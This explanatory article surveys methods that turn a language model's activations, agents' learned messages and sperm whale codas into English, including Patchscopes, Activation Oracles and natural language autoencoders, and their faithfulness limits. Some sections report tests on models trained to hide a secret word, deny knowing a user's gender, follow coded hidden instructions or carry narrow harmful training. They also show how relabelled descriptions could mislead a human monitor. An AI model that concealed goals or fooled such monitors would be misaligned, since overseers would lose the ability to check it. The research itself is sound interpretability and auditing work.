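# Translating a non-human system's representations into English with a language model

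## What is being translated, and what would make a translation right?

A large language model can write English about material that contains no English, such as the numbers inside a neural network, the messages artificial agents send each other, or the calls of an animal. Researchers often describe this as translation. The *source system* is the network, agent or animal whose states or signals they want to read, and the *interpreter* is the language model that produces the English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed example, which turned the internal numbers of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's language model, into short English paragraphs.

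Someone who reads both French and English can correct a translation from French. Nobody can read a neural network's internal representations or understand sperm whale calls in the same way, so it is less obvious what would make a translation of them correct.

The term "non-human" covers sources as different as a language model that learned from an enormous amount of human writing, a pair of agents that learned only from the rewards of a game, and a whale. Calling a source non-human doesn't imply that it has thoughts or that its signals amount to a language.

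### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. For example, GPT-3 assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" a probability more than 1,000 times that of the same sentence with "father" (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022, *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*). A model writes by repeatedly choosing a next *token* (a word or a piece of one) according to its probabilities and adding it to the text.

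The network calculates with numbers, so it first looks up an *embedding* for each token, a list of numbers that it learned in training. Tokens that the network handles similarly tend to have similar embeddings. Real models use lists of thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the token "carrot" has the embedding (0.1, −0.4, 0.7). The list passes through a stack of *layers*, blocks of arithmetic that bring in information from earlier tokens and add their results to the list. If the first few layers add (0.7, 0.1, −0.2), the result is (0.8, −0.3, 0.5). This result is an *activation*, the list of numbers that the network has computed at one layer for one position in its input.

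To check the activation for one particular property, a researcher can train a *probe*, a small classifier. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the products. With the weights (2, 0, −1) for the property "this text is about an animal", the score is 2 × 0.8 + 0 × (−0.3) − 1 × 0.5 = 1.1, and any score above zero counts as a yes. The researcher must choose the question beforehand and gets back a number. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, attributes the appeal of the newer methods to their contrast with probes, since they give a person something to read.

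*Steering* means adding a vector to the activation while the model is running and observing what the model does next. Adding (−0.6, 0, 0.2) to the example gives (0.2, −0.3, 0.7), and the probe's score falls to −0.3. If the network uses that direction to represent animals, it should become less likely to write about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale the added vector to the length of the activation h. For a direction Δ and a strength α, they replace h with h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where double bars denote a vector's length.

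*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, and most interpreters of activations are made this way. An interpreter that takes activations as input is a *verbalizer*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues insert the activation where a token's embedding would normally go. An untouched copy of the model produced nonsense because it had never been given a middle-layer activation in that position, so they fine-tuned it on activations paired with summaries of the text that produced them.

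In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the verbalizer was applied to the activation at the line break, before the model had written the second line. The verbalizer produced several short paragraphs describing a playful verse about an animal, with several suggested endings, most of them involving a rabbit. The model's own second line ended on "rabbit".

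### A message between agents and a whale's coda

The messages that trained agents exchange are also lists of numbers, but they pass from one network to another. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) describe a game in which two simulated cars must cross an intersection without seeing each other. Training rewards the pair for crossing safely, whatever form their messages take. The cars might report their exact coordinates at every step, or only signal when they enter and leave the crossing. An observer can't tell which they are doing by looking at the vectors, but could tell at once if the messages were in English. The translations are short phrases of the kind that human players use in the same game. In a related game about pictures of birds, the best-scoring translations suggested that the agents were distinguishing the birds by coarse attributes such as size and colour.

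Sperm whales exchange *codas*, bursts of 3 to 40 clicks that usually last less than two seconds. Researchers record a coda as the gaps between its clicks, so a five-click coda might become 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 seconds. Dividing each gap by the total of 0.8 gives 0.375, 0.375, 0.125, 0.125. This keeps the rhythm and discards the tempo, so a slower coda with the same rhythm gives the same numbers. In *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024) analysed 8,719 codas from one Caribbean clan. Earlier researchers had sorted these codas into 21 fixed types. Sharma and colleagues found 18 rhythms that combine with a small set of tempos, gradual stretching during an exchange, and an occasional extra click at the end of a coda.

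A transcript that records only the gaps between clicks leaves out how the clicks sound. Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Rhythm of the Deep*, note that two codas with similar timing can sound different. They passed 1,952 codas through networks that turn recordings into embeddings, with similar sounds close together, and sorted the codas into 32 forms. Researchers therefore have to decide what belongs in a whale transcript before translating it, and different decisions give different inventories of codas.

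No English translation of sperm whale codas exists yet. Sharma and colleagues consider the communicative function of many codas an open question, and National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (July 2026) still described scientists as working to decode them. *WhaleLM*, a family of sequence models trained on codas and behaviour, predicts vocalisations but does not translate them. Goldwasser and colleagues define a good translation as one close to what a hypothetical "mermaid" fluent in both English and sperm whale would give. Where English has no words for the whale's subject, they imagine the mermaid saying "(something about echolocation)" instead.

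### Information, truth and categories

That imagined translation is poor, even if every statement in it is true. We can better explain what is wrong and right about it by separating three claims that people often make together about translations.

Calling a translation right could mean any of three things. The first is that the text *carries information* about the source. This requires only that the text varies with the source, so that having the text helps someone work out which state or signal it came from. The second, which sounds stronger, is that the statements in the text are *true* of the source. The third is that the words in the text mark the source's own *categories*, as shown by what the source treats alike and what it treats differently.

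A description can be informative even when it is false. In work on Claude, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbalizer on activations from a text about Korean historical records. The output included the false claim that the text mentions the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the annals of the Joseon dynasty. A reader who had to match this description to one of a hundred documents would still probably choose correctly, because the wrong title comes from the right country and subject.

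Suppose an interpreter writes "cat" for every state about dogs and "dog" for every state about cats. Its text is false throughout, but it is as informative as before to anyone who knows about the swap. Denamganaï proved a general version of this for systems in which a second network rebuilds the activation from the description. If every description is relabelled consistently and the second network learns to undo the relabelling, the rebuilding is exactly as good as before, but a person who reads the words at face value forms false beliefs. The relabelling also preserves every distinction that the original descriptions drew. So the three claims are not successively stronger versions of one another, because a translation could respect all the source's groupings and still attach the wrong English word to each.

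Denamganaï also tested how far information and truth diverge in practice, using two openly available models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Scores run from 0, for a judge working from shuffled evidence, to 100%, for a perfect ranking. Judges using Qwen's descriptions scored 58 to 74% at identifying which conversation an account belonged to. A language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma at telling a true account of a conversation from fluent alternatives with one or two details changed. The same judge scored 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself, so the English descriptions were mostly missing the details needed to reject the altered accounts.

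Truth also depends on what a statement is about. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, consider a two-part description of a network's state. The first part names the apologetic words that trigger the state, such as "sorry" or "unfortunately". The second part says the model has chosen to break bad news gently. Anyone can check the first part against the input. The second part is about what the network is doing with those words, and it could be wrong even if the first part identifies the right state. Because a description can be partly true, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines faithfulness claim by claim. Under that definition, a faithful claim must be true of the activation and grounded in it, so a lucky guess does not qualify.

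Andreas and colleagues give an example of a translation that is true even though the two languages do not share categories. One language has a separate name for every shape, and the other has only two words, one for shapes with few sides and one for shapes with many. "Hexagon" translates into the second language as "many", which is true because a hexagon has many sides by that language's standards. But speakers of the first language treat a hexagon differently from other many-sided shapes, and no reader of the translation could discover this. The mermaid's "(something about echolocation)" has the same defect on a larger scale.

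Their example also shows that a false translation can work in practice. Suppose a listener must pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. In their set of shapes, the false word "few" reliably sends the listener to the correct lever for the hexagon, while the true word "many" does not. Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve truth because they wanted people to form correct beliefs about the agents as well as cooperate with them.

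Some dogs press buttons that play recorded words. Pilcher (2026), in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals*, reports research in which many dogs responded suitably to the words, whoever pressed the button. For example, they looked at the door when they heard "outside". Critics reply that this does not establish what the word means to the dog. They have a point, because a dog that puts the door, the lead and the owner's coat in one category would also look at the door. Sinha and Chavan are similarly careful about their 32 coda forms, which they call computational labels, not verified perceptual categories.

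### Why good English proves little

A person with poor French usually produces a translation that looks poor. A language model, however, learned to produce likely text, so it writes fluently whether or not the activation supports what it writes. Fluent prose is therefore close to certain for both faithful and unfaithful translations. The ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, so fluency should hardly change the reader's mind about whether a translation is faithful.

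The verbalizer describes Claude's activations in short paragraphs with bolded topic headings. It learned this layout from its fine-tuning summaries, which another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote in that style, and the layout reflects nothing in the activations. The content can also lack any basis in the source. The description of the carrot couplet quotes a phrase, "Wearing my white jacket", that appears nowhere in the input, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents it as an example of the method's errors. A fluent claim that nothing in the source supports is called a *confabulation*, and this one reads as well as the sentences about the rabbit.

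Šekrst and Geld argue that readers take such text for an explanation largely because it has the form of one. That seems right as a warning about readers, but the text still has some value, since the rabbit was there too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for recurring themes and checking them by other means.

### How much the source and the interpreter share

Conditions for translation are best when the interpreter starts as a copy of the source, as in the Claude work, so that both have the same architecture and vocabulary and learned from the same text. Translation is harder with a different network. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned verbalizers to answer factual questions from the activations of Llama3, a model with 8 billion parameters. A Llama3 verbalizer answered 79% of the questions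 about national currencies correctly. Ministral, a model of similar size from another company, got none of them right, and its best score on any of six kinds of question was 20%. These results cover only one pair of small models, and better training might narrow the gap.

However, a copy of the source model has most of the source's knowledge, so it may supply the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Llama3 averaged 0.64 on the same six kinds of question whether Li and colleagues gave it the activations or only the original text.

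Agents that invented their own code share no words with the interpreter, but they share a game with human players. A car is at the same place on the road whichever code is used to describe it, and a translator can use that shared situation. We can specify less of what humans share with an animal. Whales and people inhabit one physical world, and both nurse their young, but, as Goldwasser and colleagues observe, whales do not talk about smartphones, and their sonar has no human counterpart. In one of their simplified models of language, part of the bound on translation error is proportional to log n / (α²d). Here n is the number of things the target language can talk about, d measures how many relations each of them enters into, and α, between 0 and 1, is the agreement between the two languages about those relations. Halving α quadruples this part of the bound, and more recordings do not reduce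 it. A richer language, with a larger d, can compensate, but nobody has a value of α or d for sperm whales.

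## How does a language model put a network's internal states into words?

Researchers can show a language model passages of text and a record of how strongly one part of a network responded to them, and the model proposes a label for what the passages have in common. Later methods give the model the activation itself. Some insert it into a prompt and let an ordinary model continue the text, while others first train a model to answer questions about activations.

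### Labelling a unit from examples

A *neuron* in a language model is a single number in one layer's calculation, and it takes a new value at every token. In 2023 Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Many researchers adopted and extended their procedure, as Feldhus and Kopf report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025).

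The procedure starts by running a large collection of text through the source and keeping the passages in which the neuron was most active. GPT-4 reads these passages and writes a short label, such as "references to the 1980s". If the label is good, it should help to predict what the neuron does on other text. A second model, the *simulator*, therefore receives the label and a new passage, and predicts the neuron's activity at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the real activities a and the predictions p:

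r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are the averages of a and p. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activity, and a score near 0 means they don't track it. The example below uses invented numbers to compare two labels for one neuron on five words.

| Word | Real activity | Predicted from "animals" | Predicted from "farm things" |
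|---|---|---|---|
| calf | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| horse | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| carrot | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| saddle | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activities average 5, so they differ from their average by 4, 5, −4, 0 and −5. The predictions from "animals" average 4 and differ from it by 6, 6, −4, −4 and −4. The products of the paired differences add up to 90, and the squared differences add up to 82 and 120, so r = 90/√(82 × 120), or about 0.91. "Farm things" scores only 0.62, entirely because of the carrot. Without that word the order reverses, with "farm things" above 0.99 and "animals" at 0.89. The score therefore depends on the test text, which has to include cases that separate one plausible label from another. Passages that all excite the neuron strongly are unlikely to contain such cases.

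Real neurons scored much lower than this invented one. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200, or 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. A low score could mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad label, that the simulator used a good label badly, or that no short label fits the neuron. High scores are ambiguous too, because a simulator might succeed through its own skill at finding patterns, as Feldhus and Kopf point out. They also report that labels tend to be too broad and to change with the wording of the request.

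Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, though researchers disagree about how common this is. Many researchers therefore now label the output of a *sparse autoencoder* instead, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) labelled 20,000 of these directions at each of three layers of the model Qwen3-8B. About 15,000 labels per layer passed an 80% threshold on a detection test judged by GPT-5 mini. This result is not comparable with the 0.3% above, because detecting whether a direction is active is easier than predicting its strength at every token.

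The interpreter works only from inputs and response strengths, so the system it describes doesn't have to be a language model. Singh, Hsu and colleagues applied a 2023 method called *Summarize and Score* to small volumes of the human brain. They fitted a model that predicts each volume's response to text, found the phrases with the highest predicted responses, and had a language model summarise them. The language model then wrote new passages, some that fit the summary and some that didn't, and the score was the difference in predicted response between the two groups. Because the score uses predicted responses, it tests the fitted model of the brain, and any error in that model passes into the summary.

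Protein models are harder to label this way because their inputs are strings of amino acids, which mean little in English. In *InterPLM* (2024), Simon and Zou gave the interpreter database annotations of each protein as well as the strength of the response. The interpreter relies on these annotations as it relies on ordinary text when labeling GPT-2, so a property that no biologist has annotated is hard to label.

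### Putting an activation into a prompt

A label summarises how one unit behaves across many inputs. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole activation at one moment by inserting it into a model's processing of a second text.

In one example, researchers gave the model Vicuna 13B the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" and copied one layer's activation at the last token. A second prompt listed a few names, each followed by a description, and ended with the placeholder "x". As the model processed this prompt, they replaced the activation at "x" in the same layer with the copied one. The rest of the computation ran as usual, and the model wrote a description of whatever the copied activation represented.

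The model described a country in the United Kingdom, evidently Wales, when given activations from the first two layers. It described a royal title when given activations from the fourth and fifth layers, and Diana, her marriage and her humanitarian work when given the activation from the sixth. The copied activation always came from the token "Wales", so the changing descriptions show that the activation at the end of the name gradually incorporates the earlier words.

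Chen, Vondrick and Mao independently developed almost the same method in *SelfIE* (2024). A chat model can already summarise a passage in its prompt, so they put the activation where the passage would be. They then asked the model to summarise the "message", which was made up of five placeholders that all held the same activation.

Using the same model as source and interpreter helps explain how the interpreter can put activations into words without being trained to do so. The copied activation is a list of numbers of the right length, and every later layer does the same arithmetic on it whether the numbers came from the layer below or from a researcher. A direction that made the source more likely to write about animals will therefore have the same effect on the interpreter. Chen and colleagues also inserted activations at a different layer from the one they came from, usually the third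 layer. They suggest that this works because each layer adds its result to a running list, which keeps the lists at different depths in a roughly common format.

The common format seems not to extend to the very bottom of the network. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) observed in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the lists change direction sharply at the first layer and then stay fairly similar from one layer to the next. This may explain why an untouched copy of Claude produced nonsense when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inserted activations in place of embeddings.

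Two different models have no common format for their activations. The lists may differ in length, and even when they don't, the seventh number in one has nothing to do with the seventh number in the other. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore fit an *affine map*, which consists of a matrix A and a list of offsets b. They run the same texts through both models, which gives a pair of activations (h, h′) for each text, and choose A and b to minimize the sum of ‖Ah + b − h′‖² over all the pairs. If the second model held the same quantities in a different order and at twice the scale, the fitted map would reorder the numbers and double them. The interpreter then receives Ah + b in place of h.

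The map is learned from matched pairs of the two models' internal states. Because it predicts what the second model would have computed, it drops anything in h that has no counterpart in the second model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried patching only between models of the same family. Vicuna 13B generally described the names in Vicuna 7B's activations better than Vicuna 7B did, judged by overlap with Wikipedia's descriptions. In the Pythia family, the smaller model gave better descriptions, and using the larger one helped less.

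### How far to trust a patched reading

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared patching with probes on twelve kinds of fact, using the model GPT-J. Patching was clearly better on six. For example, it identified a company's chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe, and a country's typical food 63.8% of the time, compared with 5.1%. The probe was clearly better on only one kind, the general class an object belongs to.

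These margins overstate the method's advantage. A probe can only choose among answers from its training examples, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples in total. Patching also got many attempts, since an answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within 20 tokens with the activation inserted at any layer. A user who doesn't know the answer can't choose the layer that way. Still, the comparison shows that an unmodified model can extract facts for which nobody has trained a probe. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-70B-Chat to choose between two possible states of an object in a text game, it recovered 60 to 80% of the information, about as much as a probe with 100 training examples.

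The model may also keep writing beyond what the activation represents. If it produces "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have held all of this or only the name. Chen and colleagues give each token a *relevancy score*, its probability with the activation minus its probability without it, given the same preceding words. Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.70 with the activation and 0.01 without it, while "attraction", which follows "popular tourist", has probabilities of 0.92 and 0.90. The scores are 0.69 and 0.02, so the reader has reason to credit only the name to the activation.

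The model's *prior*, meaning what it would say without the activation, can also override the activation. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models phrases such as "a purple broccoli", copied the activation at the noun, and asked whether the colour of "x" was green or purple. Models tended to answer green. Across four models, readings were 11.84% to 28.47% less faithful for objects with a strong usual colour than for objects without one.

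Their correction asks the question again with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of the activation to measure the prior, then subtracts the resulting scores, weighted by α. If l is a word's score with the activation and l* is its score with the ordinary word, the corrected score is (1 + α)l − αl*. Suppose green scores 5 and purple 4 with the activation, and green scores 5 and purple 1 with the ordinary word. At α = 1, green stays at 10 − 5 = 5 and purple rises to 8 − 1 = 7, so the answer changes from green to purple. The correction improved faithfulness by up to 33% in relative terms. It requires a known word for the second question, which someone exploring an unfamiliar activation may not have.

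Even a faithful reading can lead to the wrong conclusion. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the output "Paris" as evidence that the activation encodes Paris, but leaves open whether the model treats Paris as the answer. The reading might well be the same if the model were representing Paris as an answer to reject.

### Training a model to answer questions

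Patching depends on how an ordinary model processes an activation in a position where that activation never occurred during training. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead trained a model to answer questions about activations. Each training example consists of an activation, a question about it and the correct answer.

Nobody knows in advance what an activation means, so the correct answers for training have to come from another source. Pan and colleagues had another language model write instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls such an instruction a "control prompt" because it is meant to put a known attribute into the activations. The source model processes the instruction, and the verbalizer learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the resulting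 activations. The answers are certainly true of the instruction, but they are true of the activation only if the source model represented that attribute at that layer and position. Where it didn't, training rewards the verbalizer for guessing well.

Karvonen and colleagues extended this recipe to about a million examples of three kinds and called the resulting verbalizers *Activation Oracles*.

| Training task | Examples | What the oracle learns to write |
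|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | An answer about the source's persona or rules |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example to "Is this statement true?" |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The words just before or just after the activation |

Context prediction needs no labels, because the surrounding text already provides the answers. The training also takes little compute, about ten hours on one graphics processor for Qwen3-8B. Training by reconstruction, which the next section describes, needs no written answers at all.

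A prompt to the oracle contains the number of the source layer, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and then the question in English. Karvonen and colleagues scale each activation v to the length of h, the oracle's own activation at the placeholder just after the second layer, and then add v to h, as in the steering formula in the first section with α = 1.

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation v of (0, 20) shrinks to (0, 5), and adding it to h gives (3, 9). Pan and colleagues had replaced h with v, but when Karvonen and colleagues tried this after the second layer, the numbers at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training. Matching the lengths prevents that and lets one oracle accept activations of very different sizes. It also discards v's original length, so (0, 2) would have given the same result as (0, 20).

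### Secret words and hidden goals

Karvonen and colleagues tested these oracles on 20 copies of the model Gemma-2-9B, each of which an earlier team had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it, as in the game Taboo. The researchers told each copy to reveal its word, collected its activations while it refused, and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. It had no list of options to choose from, so 21% is far above chance. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma, which had no secret word.

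The other two secrets gave less clear results. Some models had learned to treat the user as a man or as a woman and to deny knowing which. The oracle identified the gender 97% of the time, but a random guess would be right half the time. Other models followed a hidden instruction they received in coded form. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions and the best earlier internal method recovered 52%, but according to Anthropic's account of the work, prompting the models to reveal the secret worked better than either.

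To test the oracle on hidden goals, the researchers used six models that had been further trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. They subtracted the original model's activations from the further-trained model's activations on the same harmless prompt, so that the difference would reflect the extra training, and asked the oracle to describe it. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 read ten of the descriptions and guessed what the model had been trained on. Its guesses averaged 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, about the same as with a more laborious method that needs tuning for each model.

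A score of 2 means that the agent named the subject, such as finance, without noticing that the advice was bad. The test shows that the oracle could find the topic of a model's training from a prompt about something else, but not that it could recognise a harmful goal. The test could hardly have shown more, since only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably on general questions.

### The effect of more varied training

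Karvonen and colleagues found that training on all three kinds of data gave the best results in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. The larger amount of data could have explained this, so they trained two versions on 400,000 examples each and gave 60% of one version's examples to context prediction. That version did better on most tests even though it saw fewer questions and answers, so variety helped independently of quantity. Training on the full million examples worked better still. The benefit was uneven. It was large for Qwen3-8B, but on the secret-keeping tests with the other models, training on questions about instructions alone was enough to rival earlier methods.

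Question quality also matters. Bauer and colleagues objected that many questions in the *LatentQA* data ask for details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not hold, which teaches an oracle to guess. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the source model's written reasoning into two parts. Claude then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from the first part's activations. This change alone raised the average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Also using activations from five neighbouring layers, text written by the source model and a stronger insertion raised it to 0.435.

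Bauer and colleagues still call the gains in capability marginal. The oracles they trained for particular tasks consistently matched simple probes but never clearly beat them. An oracle is therefore most useful when a researcher has too many questions, or too few labelled examples, to train a probe for each. The general pipeline of Karvonen and colleagues transfers between models, at least on easy questions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied it unchanged to Qwen2.5-7B, and the new oracle scored between 84% and 92.5% on yes/no tasks outside its training, where chance is 50%.

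### What the question does to the answer

An oracle is easy to use because it takes questions, but its answers depend heavily on the wording. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested this on 16 responses, using activations that covered the words of an answer the source model had already written, which should be an easy case. Asked "What answer is this model going to give?", the oracle was right in 2 of the 16 cases. Asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations, it was right in 7. Only a closed question that named the possible answers met the standard set beforehand, roughly 10 out of 16. A negative result from an oracle is therefore weak evidence unless the same wording has worked on a case with a known answer.

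Naming the possible answers in a question can also distort the result, because the oracle can build its answer out of the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, with the options in both orders, and averaged the results to offset a tendency to favour the option mentioned last. Open questions can contain cues too. For example, "What is the secret word in this text?" implies that there is one. That is harmless in a test where every model has a secret, but an auditor with an ordinary model could easily get a confident answer to the same question. The obvious control is to ask the oracle the same question about models that have no secret.

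Oracles show a different bias on yes/no questions. Bauer and colleagues found that those based on Qwen often answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, meaning that a model tells users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But its relative preference for "Yes" over "No" contained information that its one-word answers did not show. This preference was higher in sycophantic cases, and it would rank a random sycophantic case above a random ordinary one 83% of the time.

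*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle's plain-text answers carry no such graded signal of certainty, and that asking the oracle to state its confidence reveals almost nothing about whether it is right. It also cites an earlier finding that about half of the free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. Training an oracle to be less vague can lead it to invent more details. When Bauer and colleagues trained theirs to be more specific, it at first made more claims that were definitely wrong, although their complete training method reduced both vagueness and wrong claims.

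Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly helps identify its more reliable answers. On the Taboo test, a single answer from an oracle in the study by Bauer and colleagues was right 46.6% of the time. They then drew ten answers for each case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. The oracle was right in 94.3% of those cases, but they made up only 19.4% of the total, so this method gives no answer for the other four fifths. Requiring agreement filters out random errors but not mistakes that the oracle makes every time, such as those that come from its prior.

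Anthropic also worries that an oracle may be so capable that it reports its own inferences as the model's. Suppose a model represents several clues about a user but has not inferred from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess nationality could combine the clues itself and report "Irish" as the model's belief. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found a related problem with politically censored topics, where the oracle's prior knowledge dominated its answers. A later section covers tests that separate the oracle's knowledge from the model's.

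### Scoring phrases instead of writing freely

Having the interpreter rank candidate phrases by how well they fit the activation can limit what it invents. Older methods called *lenses* rank only single tokens, but many concepts take several tokens to name. Suppose a model is completing a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should represent the concept of a black hole before it outputs "event horizon", but a lens can only return "black", which would fit black coffee equally well.

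*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes *Concept Lens*, a method that finds candidate phrases and then scores them in a separate step. It takes high-ranking tokens such as "black" and has the model complete each into a phrase that suits the context. To score "black hole", it puts the phrase into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The activations during the sentence about Paris carry a trace of the remembered phrase. The method subtracts the part of these activations that is common to all phrases, then compares the direction of what remains with that of the activation under study. The score does not depend on how likely the model was to write the phrase.

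Gong, Huang and Wang tested this on 2,400 sentences that require the model to use an unstated concept, using five models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The right phrase reached the top ten in 36.6% or 54.5% of cases, depending on which lens supplied the tokens, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method that scores a fixed list of concepts. Most failures came from the search for candidate phrases. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates themselves, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and lens.

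A ranking can still mislead, because something always comes first even if every candidate is wrong. But the method can detect differences that don't show in the model's answer. A model answered that Noor was the youngest in both a consistent and a contradictory version of a puzzle about ages. Concept Lens picked out the phrase "youngest person" for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one.

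## How can an interpreter be trained when no correct translation is known?

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) can be trained without the known answers that oracles need. It borrows a check used for human languages, translating a text back and comparing the result with the original. The verbalizer describes an activation in English, and a second model, the *reconstructor*, tries to recover the activation from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original activation, the more training reinforces descriptions of that kind.

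Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026 and applied it to three Claude models and several open ones. Anthropic counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

### From activation to text and back

Both models start as copies of the source, which stays unchanged. The verbalizer is prompted to write four or five snippets of text about the inserted activation. In most of the Claude work, the activation comes from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

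The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to that one. It reads the description inside its own short prompt, and the researchers take its activation at the last token. As Šekrst and Geld explain, this activation comes from a network reading a description, so it differs from that of a network reading the original text. The researchers train an affine map, like the one used for patching between models, to convert the first activation into the second.

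Before comparing the original activation h with the recovered activation ĥ, the researchers scale both to length 1, which discards any information in the original's length. The loss L is the average squared distance between them, over many activations and descriptions:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The *fraction of variance explained* (FVE) compares this loss with that of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always returns the average activation h̄:

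FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose a test set contains only the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first activation and (0.6, 0.8) for the second. The squared errors are 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08 and 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40, which average 0.24. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52. Scored separately, the first description would get a good score of 0.84 and the second a poor score of 0.20, a difference that the combined FVE hides.

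### Why the two models learn differently

The reconstructor takes a description and outputs a list of numbers. The squared distance between this list and the original activation changes smoothly with the reconstructor's weights, so calculus gives the direction to adjust each weight to reduce it. This is ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets.

The verbalizer affects the loss only through the words it chooses. A small change to its weights might make "rabbit" slightly more probable than "hare", but the description contains one word or the other, so the loss can't be differentiated through that choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train the verbalizer by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward.

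For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and the reconstructor scores each one. If four descriptions lead to squared distances of 0.30, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.50, the average is 0.40, so training makes the first description more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the other two roughly as they were. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used eight descriptions for each of 256 activations at every step. The reward applies to the whole description, so training reinforces a useless sentence in a successful description as much as the sentence that helped.

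The two models learn from the same batch of descriptions, and each has to adapt to the other's changes. The form of the reward also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the error on a logarithmic scale because a few unusually long activations in Gemma-3-27B produced very large errors. They later removed that problem by scaling every activation to length 1. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE. Two NLAs with equal reconstruction scores can therefore differ in readability.

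### Starting from Claude's guesses

The loss doesn't require the description to be in English. In some early runs that started from plain copies of the source, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) went up while the text degenerated into garble that the reconstructor could use but a person couldn't.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*, which is ordinary fine-tuning on examples. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The last item must describe the very end of the text. One text, a history of arrests at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's list covers the chronicle style, the move to the following day's events and the likelihood of more quoted speech, and it ends with the need to complete "Joseon".

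The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude writes the training summaries without access to the activations, guessing from the text what a model would be attending to, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary documents instead of conversations, partly to keep Claude from speculating about an assistant's personality.

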